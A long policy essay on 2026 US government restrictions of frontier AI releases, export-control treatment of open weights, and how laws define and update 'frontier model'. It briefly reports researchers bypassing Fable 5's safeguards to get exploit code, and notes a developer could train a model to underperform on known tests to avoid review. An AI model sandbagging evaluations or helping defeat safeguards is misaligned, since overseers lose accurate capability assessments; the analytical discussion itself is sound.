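### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government intervened in two releases before it had finished either the threshold or the framework. On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

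On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

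The Commerce Department had used export controls. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but its restrictions covered foreign nationals from every country. The essay argues that answering a foreigner's prompt probably doesn't count as an export, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

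Ten days after an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the government required licences for two frontier models. The two acts do not formally contradict each other, because the disclaimer covers only Section 3 of the order and the Commerce Department imposed the requirement under other laws. Section 3 gives the department only a consulting role.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the restrictions lifted. If its results are right, the government withdrew a closed model over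 something people could already do with other models, including one from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what the company had needed to do to satisfy officials. Anthropic later said it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

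The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first gave access to what OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls "a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports stricter controls that the company had not expected, with the government approving each customer and limiting the launch to about 20 partners.

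OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month by then. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The whole process took about six weeks, including the 12-day public preview stage.

The preview covered three models. OpenAI called the strongest, Sol, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity, but reported that it did not reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The middle model, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April. The weakest, Luna, was cheap. It is unclear whether officials asked OpenAI to hold back all three or only Sol.

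The table applies the definition reported in August to these models as they stood on release, with Kimi K3 for comparison.

| Model | Closed-source? | State of the art? | National security risk? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Anthropic's account of its hacking ability | Almost certainly |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether its safeguards count | Probably |
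| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | No, similar to GPT-5.5 | Unclear | Probably not |
| Kimi K3 | No | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | No |

Reporting on the August framework also leaves unclear whether officials should consider a model's safeguards when deciding if it is covered. This matters for Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but, Anthropic argues, has no unique offensive abilities because of its safeguards. Biden's order and the European Commission's guidelines both disregard such safeguards.

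### The case for secret criteria

There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Its test problems may include unpatched software flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. Hackers could also use a published threshold to identify available models that fall just below it, and foreign governments could learn which skills worry the NSA. A company could avoid the label by training its model to do badly on the known tests while keeping most of the underlying ability.

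These reasons apply to the test problems and, to a lesser extent, to the passing score, but not to the framework's general terms. A hacker gains nothing from learning whether the framework covers open models, which rivals a "state-of-the-art" model has to match, or which official makes the decision. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that some tests could contain classified information, but an official also said that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

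Secrecy also does little to prevent gaming when the companies with the most to gain from it have already read the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big companies saw the preview and open-source developers were largely left out. A small company approaching the frontier for the first time has to guess at terms that its largest competitors helped revise.

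The government could describe its threshold in words without revealing the tests. OpenAI took roughly this approach with Sol. It publicly reported that the model found browser bugs but could not turn them into a complete attack on its own, and OpenAI did not identify the bugs. With a similar description of the threshold, developers would know what kind of ability leads to a review, and the NSA could keep its test problems and scores secret.

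### The case for exempting open models

No official explanation for the exemption was publicly known by early December. The exemption makes a difference only when an open model reaches state-of-the-art capability, because the definition already excludes less capable models. That is also when the government would most want to test the model. Dahlkamp and colleagues write that open models do not yet match the best American products. This is one possible reason for the exemption, but it would also make the exemption unnecessary for now.

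Another reason is that foreign developers would not volunteer. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never the right tool for Chinese open models. His point is fair for Chinese companies, but it doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out American developers of open models, some of whom might want to take part.

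The exemption may instead be meant to protect competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it feared Chinese models. A month of review in a secure facility would be a proportionately larger burden for a small developer than for OpenAI. Early access for trusted partners also makes less sense for a model that everyone can soon download, although a few weeks' head start could still help defenders patch their software.

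However, the exemption could hurt the companies it is supposed to help. Nolan reports that some open-source developers worry customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". An exempt open-source developer in Europe avoids paperwork and loses nothing, but one in the United States may miss out on something customers value. The government could avoid this problem by letting developers of open models volunteer for a review before release and promising not to restrict the models afterwards. This would still be consistent with the protection for released models that Axios describes.

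### Licensing without public criteria

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It says the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that these powers amount to a licensing system Congress never authorised. Companies also know what happened to Anthropic, which gives them a reason not to refuse a review.

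The Center worries mainly that officials could abuse the lack of public rules. They could secretly name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or delay one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The Center does not claim that either has happened, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Adam Conner wrote both the Center's article and the October piece on the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent criticisms.

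Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, made a similar complaint to Nolan, saying that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also objects that officials acted against Fable 5 without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had begun to rely on the model. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without statutory authority, and the order does not invoke any. If so, keeping the scheme voluntary on paper also protects it from a legal challenge.

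Anthropic and OpenAI both accept government review in principle. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step towards a repeatable process and said it should not become the default. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that both companies were pressing the administration to write down a procedure. The administration has since written one but has not published it, so a new company still cannot read it.

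The charge of licensing fits the events of June well. The government stopped one company's models and asked another to limit its launch, and a cabinet secretary used the word "approve". The evidence is thinner for the period since August, as no company is publicly known to have declined a review under the finished framework and suffered for it. The White House has not published a list of participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company has declined. The Brennan Center expected developers to be free to release a model after the 30 days, even over the government's objections, but to fear legal and financial retaliation.

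## "Open" in export control and trade policy

The August framework reportedly leaves out open models, and US export law has a similar exclusion based on an older term, "published". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what American goods, software and technology need a government licence before anyone may send them abroad or share them with a foreign national. Published technology is outside the regulations, so it needs no licence for any destination.

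### What "published" means

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines published material as unclassified technology and software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include library books, subscriptions that anyone may buy, talks at open conferences and files on public websites. Requiring export licenses for these would achieve little, since a foreign government could read or download them.

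The definition depends on public availability, not on the four freedoms of open-source software. A developer could post a model's weights under a licence that bans all commercial use and keep the training data and code secret, and the weights would still count as published.

The licence may affect whether an open-weight model counts as published. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's note, advises that it does. The phrase "further dissemination" suggests that a model might not count as published if its licence bans users from passing on copies. But the regulations treat library books as published, even though copyright stops readers from copying most of them. The phrase more likely refers to restrictions that keep the information itself from spreading, such as a confidentiality agreement.

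| Weights | Open source under the OSI's definition? | Licence passes the EU's test? | Published in US export law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Apparently yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | No | No | Probably, since its main limits concern commercial use |
| Llama 4 | No | No | Probably, despite the terms for Europeans |
| Any model sent only to selected researchers | No | No | Usually not |

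The exclusion for published material has exceptions, including some encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The regulations control encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". The same reasoning could apply to model weights, which people use to run models rather than read for information. The Commerce Department could control open-weight models by adding them to these exceptions.

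### The 2024 report on "widely available" weights

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the Commerce Department to study whether open weights needed special treatment. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report defines an open foundation model as a dual-use foundation model whose developer has released the weights to the public, for example as a download.

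This definition ignores the licence. NTIA lists Meta and the Allen Institute for AI together as developers that have released widely available weights, although only the Allen Institute's OLMo passed the Open Source Initiative's test. Ignoring the licence makes sense in a study of risk, because terms of use will not deter a criminal who has downloaded a model.

The report credits open weights with bringing less wealthy organisations into AI research and reducing the control of a few large developers. Because closed models were ahead, NTIA considered their abilities a good guide to what open models would later be able to do. It therefore recommended audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones. Such audits can give early warning as long as open models lag behind, but the warning gets shorter as the gap closes, and there would be none if an open model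 took the lead.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, extended export controls to model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Officials would presume approval for 18 allies and refusal for nearly everywhere else, though companies based in an allied country could often export without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

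Published weights were exempt. The bureau wrote that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now", because small research groups could study the models' safety and small companies could build products such as translation tools. It also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The exemption also covered closed models that a company had built from published ones, unless the company's extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure explained below, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first number as 2 × 10^25.) A company like Airbnb could therefore fine-tune an open model of any size for customer service without an export licence. California's SB 53 does not make clear how it treats a company that does this.

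The rule also dealt with distillation, which the state laws do not. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the computation that produced the data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to add the computation used to train it. The student model in the earlier example takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below SB 53's threshold. Under the Diffusion rule, adding the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train its closed teacher gives about 3.02 × 10^26, about three times that rule's threshold.

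The rule covered closed weights trained abroad on chips under US control, so it could have applied to a Chinese company that secretly distilled an American model. The rule would not have applied if the company had published the new model's weights.

### A closed model no stronger than the best open one

The Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to exempt closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, reasoning that no one has reason to steal a weaker closed model when a stronger one is free to download. However, the legal text compares the amount of training behind the two models rather than what they can do.

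The text works in three steps:

1. Find the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. This is the benchmark figure, here called B.
3. Exempt any closed model trained with fewer than B operations.

A closed model therefore needs a licence only if its training reached both 10^26 and B. Suppose that B is 2 × 10^26:

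| Closed model | Training operations | Ability compared with the best open model | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient but small | 1.5 × 10^26 | Weaker | No |
| Wasteful | 3 × 10^26 | Weaker | Yes |
| Trained with a secret, better method | 1.5 × 10^26 | Stronger | No |
| Large and well made | 3 × 10^26 | Stronger | Yes |

The second and third rows are wrong by the bureau's own reasoning. The wasteful model needs a licence even though anyone can download a better one. The model trained with a secret method is worth stealing but needs no licence. The bureau knew about such methods and cited them as one reason closed models were ahead.

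In January 2025 the exemption would probably have helped no one. DeepSeek-V3, then among the strongest open models, had taken about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If B was close to that figure, every closed model below B was also far below 10^26 operations and needed no licence anyway. A closed model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have needed a licence even if it only equalled DeepSeek-V3. As open developers became more efficient, their progress did less to help the owners of closed models.

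*The Parting Blow*, a note from another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, points out that the exemption let the threshold rise as open models improved. B could not fall when methods got better, because the bureau wanted to give exporters some certainty. Exporters could use official guidance to classify their own models or ask the bureau to do it, a task the firm thought might be very difficult for them. Comparing benchmark scores directly would have matched the bureau's reasoning better, but a company seeking to export its model would then have had a reason to make it score badly.

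### Abandoned but still on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and it has not enforced the rule since. However, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the department had not formally removed the rule by mid-2026. The eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still contained the provisions for closed weights in August.

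The position on weights is particularly unclear. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* observed that the bureau did not specifically address them when it dropped the rule. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the department planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule. It sent a final text to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew the text in March. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, considered it too early to review the planned rescission but treated the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule as a separate rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

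A company with a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations is subject to a written licence requirement that the government has promised not to enforce. The requirement does not apply to open weights, because they fall under the "published" exclusion, which is older than the Diffusion rule and does not depend on it.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Export controls are meant to keep American technology from reaching rivals. Since at least 2025, officials in Washington have also worried about rivals' technology entering the United States. By the summer of 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese, and American companies were building on them. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after the US government restricted Anthropic's models, and advertised that any business could download and run it on its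 own hardware.

In June, Anthropic complained to a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called distillation theft and said the government could impose sanctions for it.

The evidence about K3 is disputed. SiliconANGLE reports strong suspicions of industrial-scale distillation but no evidence that K3 learned from Anthropic's Mythos. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts that Moonshot could have used Fable 5, which had been available only briefly.

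Axios and Lawfare describe several measures that officials had considered:

- An executive order, first discussed in 2025, would make American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models.
- The Commerce Department could put Moonshot or other developers on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American items.
- The department could also use its powers over technology supply chains.
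- Security agencies could publish an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

A model's openness affects each measure differently. Liability for hosts would affect companies that run K3 for customers, which is how most Americans would use it because the model needs at least a dozen expensive chips. It would have much less effect on small models that people run on their own laptops. The Entity List is poorly suited to the purpose because it mainly controls what a listed company receives. A listing could make chips harder for Moonshot to buy, but downloading K3 brings technology into the United States, and the export regulations don't cover published weights anyway. Axios nevertheless describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access. Companies might well stop using a listed developer's model out of caution, even if the law did not require it.

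#### The July letter

In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after their absence attracted attention. Anthropic had not signed by 29 July.

The letter argues that open weights lower prices by creating competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and that they let customers control their own data without depending on one supplier. It uses the term "open weights", not "open source", so its argument covers models like K3 whose licences restrict some commercial uses. Nvidia also has an interest in the outcome, because anyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips.

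Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open-weight models. According to SiliconANGLE, the company wants the government to control exports of powerful chips, prevent industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. None of these policies needs a definition of "open", because the first two concern how a developer makes a model and the third depends on what the model can do.

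Masnick replies that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good. He compares distillation to reading, since a developer learns from another model's answers much as that model learned from books. He points out that Anthropic built a library of pirated books and paid a large settlement over it, and that it has never released an open-weight model. He thinks restrictions would leave developers worldwide building on Chinese models instead of American ones.

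His comparison with reading is weaker than it looks, because a company that collects millions of answers through accounts that forbid this is breaking an agreement, whatever one thinks of copyright. But he has a point about the effect of Anthropic's policies. Even a test that treats all models alike is harder for an open model to pass, because its developer cannot rely on filters or on monitoring users. Above some level of ability, such a test could in effect ban the release of open weights. That may be justified if the danger is real, but it would bind American developers more surely than Chinese ones.

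The August framework did not settle the dispute. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the framework's hands-off treatment of open models could boost Chinese developers, "which is probably not what they want".

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on AI technology in October 2026. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption resembles the American one and covers models such as DeepSeek V4 that are already on the internet.

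If technology that is already public is exempt, the simplified licence must be for technology that is not yet public, so a developer would apparently need permission before releasing a controlled model for the first time. Publishing weights may therefore count as an export in China, whereas in the United States it removes them from export control. The simplified procedure could be a formality, or it could let the Chinese government see every important model before foreigners do, depending largely on how officials run it.

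The effect also depends on what "open-source" means in the draft. If it refers to weights that anyone can download, the simplified procedure would cover a successor to Kimi K3. If it requires an open-source licence, Moonshot would have to drop its revenue limit or go through the ordinary procedure. Chinese companies often use the term loosely, so without a clear definition officials would have to decide case by case.

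| | US export regulations | NTIA's 2024 report | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word used | "Published" | "Widely available" | "Open-source" and already public |
| Main test | Anyone can get it and pass it on | The public can download the weights | Already public through a release or paper |
| Does the licence matter? | Only, perhaps, if it limits redistribution | No | Depends on what "open-source" means |
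| Permission for a first release? | No | Not applicable | Apparently, by a simplified procedure |

When their export rules refer to openness, both governments mainly mean "available". This suits export controls, which restrict the movement of technology and serve no purpose once everyone has it. But it is unclear what counts as open when availability is partial, unauthorised or temporary.

### Weights for approved users

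In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. Weights shared this way are not "widely available" in NTIA's sense or already public in the sense of the Chinese draft, and they would not normally count as "published" in the United States because the public cannot get them. If a model like this had exceeded the Diffusion rule's threshold, sending it to a researcher in Brazil would have required a licence.

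It is hard to say how much of a barrier makes weights closed. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, guidance for the university's researchers, describes a public website "with no access controls". Taken literally, that would exclude a model with a simple download form. The regulation itself is less strict, since it accepts subscriptions open to any individual who wants one. A download form should therefore be acceptable if everyone can complete it, but not if a committee picks the recipients. A form that rejects applicants from certain countries falls somewhere between.

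The regulation also counts material as published before its public release when an author sends it to foreign co-authors, reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research and intends to make it public if a publisher or conference accepts it. The regulation mentions datasets and algorithms, so weights that accompany a paper might qualify, but a private preview for business customers would not.

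### Leaked weights

About a week after Meta began sharing LLaMA, somebody posted the weights publicly online. The model was too small for any export threshold, so whether it counted as open made no difference to its export treatment. If a larger model leaked, its treatment would depend on whether a leak counts as publication.

The regulation's test is whether technology "has been made available to the public", and it doesn't specify who must have done it. On a literal reading, a model released by a thief would count as published. The old official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives this reading some support. In one of its examples, a scientist's grant required the Department of Energy to clear a paper before publication. Publishing without clearance could bring penalties under other laws, but the paper would still be outside export control. However, the scientist was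 the paper's author, while a thief has no right to release the model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" among those who can use a closed model, so theft alone does not make a model open. The remark does not cover a thief who then posts the weights publicly.

Under the Diffusion rule, if a leak counted as publication, the leaked model could have become the most advanced published model and raised B for everyone. A leak from one leading laboratory might then have freed its competitors' closed models from the licence requirement. This follows from the bureau's reasoning, since spies would no longer need to steal models weaker than the leaked one. If a leak did not count as publication, a licence would still be required for weights that the whole world already has, which would burden only people who obey the law. It would be better to treat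 the weights as published but punish whoever leaked them, as the 2011 guidance did with the scientist.

### Weights withdrawn after release

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took it down within about a day, because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already copied the weights and put them back online.

A model that its developer no longer offers remains published for export purposes if the public can still get it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can therefore work only at the right chokepoints. The law firm Paul Weiss likewise warns that government action after a release may fail when the model is open. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, but Moonshot could not switch off other people's copies of K3.

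The law is less clear if nobody kept a copy, which is unlikely for a popular model but conceivable for one that takes up more than a terabyte and was online for an hour. The regulation's phrase "has been made available" could mean that weights published for even an hour remain open permanently. It could also mean that the weights must still be available, in which case they would become closed again and the developer would need a licence to send them abroad. The second reading fits the purpose of the control better, because there would again be something to protect. But an exporter would then have to prove that a copy still existed somewhere, and the government would have to prove that none did.

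## Ways to write and update a legal definition

Before the AI Diffusion rule, the US had already based export controls on a count of computer operations. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) a machine could perform. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to qualify as supercomputers, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

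Raising the MTOPS threshold could not have fixed the measure, because MTOPS rated the speed of a single machine and a buyer could link many cheap, uncontrolled machines together to get the power of a supercomputer. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure. Lawmakers who define a fast-moving technology therefore have to plan for changes to both the threshold and the measure. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to provide for both.

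Legal definitions can be compared by whether a developer can tell in advance if the law covers it, whether the definition tracks risk, whether anyone can update it, and who is accountable for the changes. An exporter could calculate a machine's MTOPS rating before selling it and so tell whether the law applied, but the rating stopped tracking what the government was worried about.

### "And" and "or" in California's SB 1047

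SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had two quite different definitions of a "covered model" during its passage. The text that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model that met *either* of these tests:

1. The developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
2. The developer used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect the model to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks.

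In the final text, a newly trained model had to both exceed the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. The table applies both versions to four invented models.

| Model | Operations | Training cost | As good as a 10^26 model from 2024? | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and expensive | 3 × 10^26 | $420 million | Yes | Covered | Covered |
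| Equally large, trained years later on cheaper chips | 3 × 10^26 | $60 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Smaller but efficient | 5 × 10^25 | $70 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Small | 10^24 | $1.4 million | No | Not covered | Not covered |

The capability test in the May text came after an "or", so it could only add models to the category, while the cost floor in the final text came after an "and", so it could only remove them. According to *Legal Considerations*, the May text guarded against missing efficient models and the final text against covering cheap ones. The cost floor made no immediate difference because any run above 10^26 operations in 2024 would have cost more than $100 million, but it would have begun to matter as computing became cheaper.

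The May text would have been awkward to apply. Probably no developer had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so a company would have had to compare its own model with one that did not exist. It could have estimated that model's benchmark scores from scaling laws, but two honest companies might have reached different answers. But the test depended on what a developer could reasonably expect, so a company could at least have attempted an answer before training.

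Under the final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of "covered model" by regulation every year, starting by January 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency had missed that first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted, which is a sensible precaution against leaving the law without a threshold.

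However, the agency could have changed only the compute thresholds, not the $100 million floor, which was part of the statute. If it had lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations to cover models like DeepSeek-V3, the bill would still not have covered that model, which by DeepSeek's estimate cost less than $6 million to train. The agency could have narrowed the category as much as it liked by raising the threshold, but it could have expanded it only to models that cost more than $100 million.

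President Biden's 2023 executive order joined two compute thresholds with "or", which let its temporary definition follow risk more closely without any testing. The definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences, such as DNA. Developers could still calculate in advance whether a model would be covered, except where it was unclear whether a mixed dataset was "primarily" biological.

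### The European Commission's delegated acts

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators in response to developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can then block the act within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. This lets them veto changes without having to pass a new law for each one.

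The Commission's power to change the threshold is clearer than its power to change the metric. It can add benchmarks, but Article 51(3) does not appear to let it remove training compute from the Act. If compute became as poor a guide as MTOPS did, the Commission could raise the threshold so high that it hardly mattered and designate dangerous models individually, but a cleaner solution would need new legislation.

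The ability to amend the threshold quickly has not yet made much difference. The Commission was still reviewing the threshold more than two years after the Act entered into force, and no amendment was publicly known by early December 2026.

### What California's Department of Technology can do

Accounts of SB 53 disagree about who can change its definitions. Curl's article in Lawfare (2025) says the Department of Technology can "update this definition". Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) says the department has "broader regulatory authority" than New York's original act provided. But *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the same organisation, says the Legislature must adopt any update. A law firm's note on the blog Regulatory Oversight says the department must "update the law" but, later in the same paragraph, says the Legislature must approve any changes.

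In AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), Section 22757.14 requires the department to advise on whether three of the law's definitions need changing, and how: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must then report its advice to the Legislature. The section does not let the department change the definitions itself.

Two other pieces of evidence support this reading. SB 53 expressly says that a different body, the Office of Emergency Services, "may adopt regulations" recognising equivalent federal rules on incident reports, so its drafters knew how to grant such a power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also recorded that legislators had replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition with the department's annual recommendations.

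The department must consider whether a definition is simple, predictable and open to outside checks. It must also consult academics, industry and the open-source community, and consider thresholds in international standards and federal policy. If a federal law or regulation defines the category, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. No federal statute defines it yet, and the threshold for a "covered frontier model" is classified, which makes it hard for California to copy.

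The review's aim of keeping "frontier model" for models at the frontier has more to do with how advanced a model is compared with others than with how dangerous it is. An older model that could still help someone carry out a cyberattack would fall outside this aim, although the law's general purposes might give the department a reason to mention it.

The California Department of Technology invited comments on each definition until 1 June 2026 through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It told people not to send confidential information because it might publish their answers with their names. This policy makes the process easy for the public to follow, but it probably kept out some of the most useful evidence, since many companies keep their training compute secret.

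The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. No report was publicly known by early December. If the Legislature responds with an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, nineteen months after the department stopped taking comments. If training compute for leading models keeps doubling about every six months, it will grow about ninefold over those nineteen months.

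Legislators can act faster with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The slow route is more accountable, since voters can see who voted for a change and remove them from office.

#### Definitions for stronger powers

A mistake in California's definition currently has limited consequences. A company may have to publish a document it shouldn't have to, or the public may not get a document it should. The consequences would be greater under the recommendations announced in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These recommendations include mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor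 without human input.

The announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies", oversight of "powerful AI models" and shutdown of "dangerous systems", but gives no threshold for any of them. A single definition of "frontier model" would probably not suit all of these powers. Testing during training has to begin before anyone knows what the model can do, which favours a compute threshold. An emergency shutdown comes after something has gone wrong, when officials can look at what the system is doing and its training compute hardly matters.

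### How far US courts let agencies define terms

Congress could give a federal agency the power to update a legal definition, which SB 53 withholds from California's Department of Technology. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), Congress would have to grant that power much more explicitly than before.

The dispute over "small electric motors" shows why. The energy statute told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards and testing requirements for these motors but did not expressly tell it to define the term. The department still won under the old doctrine. Today it would have to persuade a court that its power to set standards implied a power to define the term. Otherwise its expertise would count only as far as the judges found it convincing.

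*Legal Considerations* applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose Congress enacted SB 1047's May 2024 definition without saying who should determine how much compute is now needed to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Any agency that published a figure could be sued over its authority to do so, and fear of a lawsuit might lead it to regulate more cautiously.

A statute that expressly lets an agency update the compute threshold would prevent that lawsuit but would not solve the problem that ended MTOPS. If compute stopped being a useful measure, an agency allowed to change only the number might not be able to switch to benchmarks.

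A broader grant of power is subject to the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it can decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used that name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it struck down a rule on power plants' carbon emissions.

*Legal Considerations* imagines a law that requires licences for frontier models and lets the Bureau of Industry and Security set the "technical conditions" that define them. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then developers invent a new kind of system that needs little compute to match the best models, and the bureau adds a capability test to cover it. Because the systems would be economically important and the new test would be less objective than the old one, a court inclined against regulation could rule that Congress had not clearly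 authorised the change.

Supporters of the doctrine think elected representatives should make such major decisions. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, replied that Congress wrote the Clean Air Act broadly because it knew that circumstances and science would change. Her point applies strongly to AI, since nobody drafting a law now can list the training methods that will be used in 2036. But the supporters' concern applies too, because an agency free to define "frontier" could decide which companies need a licence to operate.

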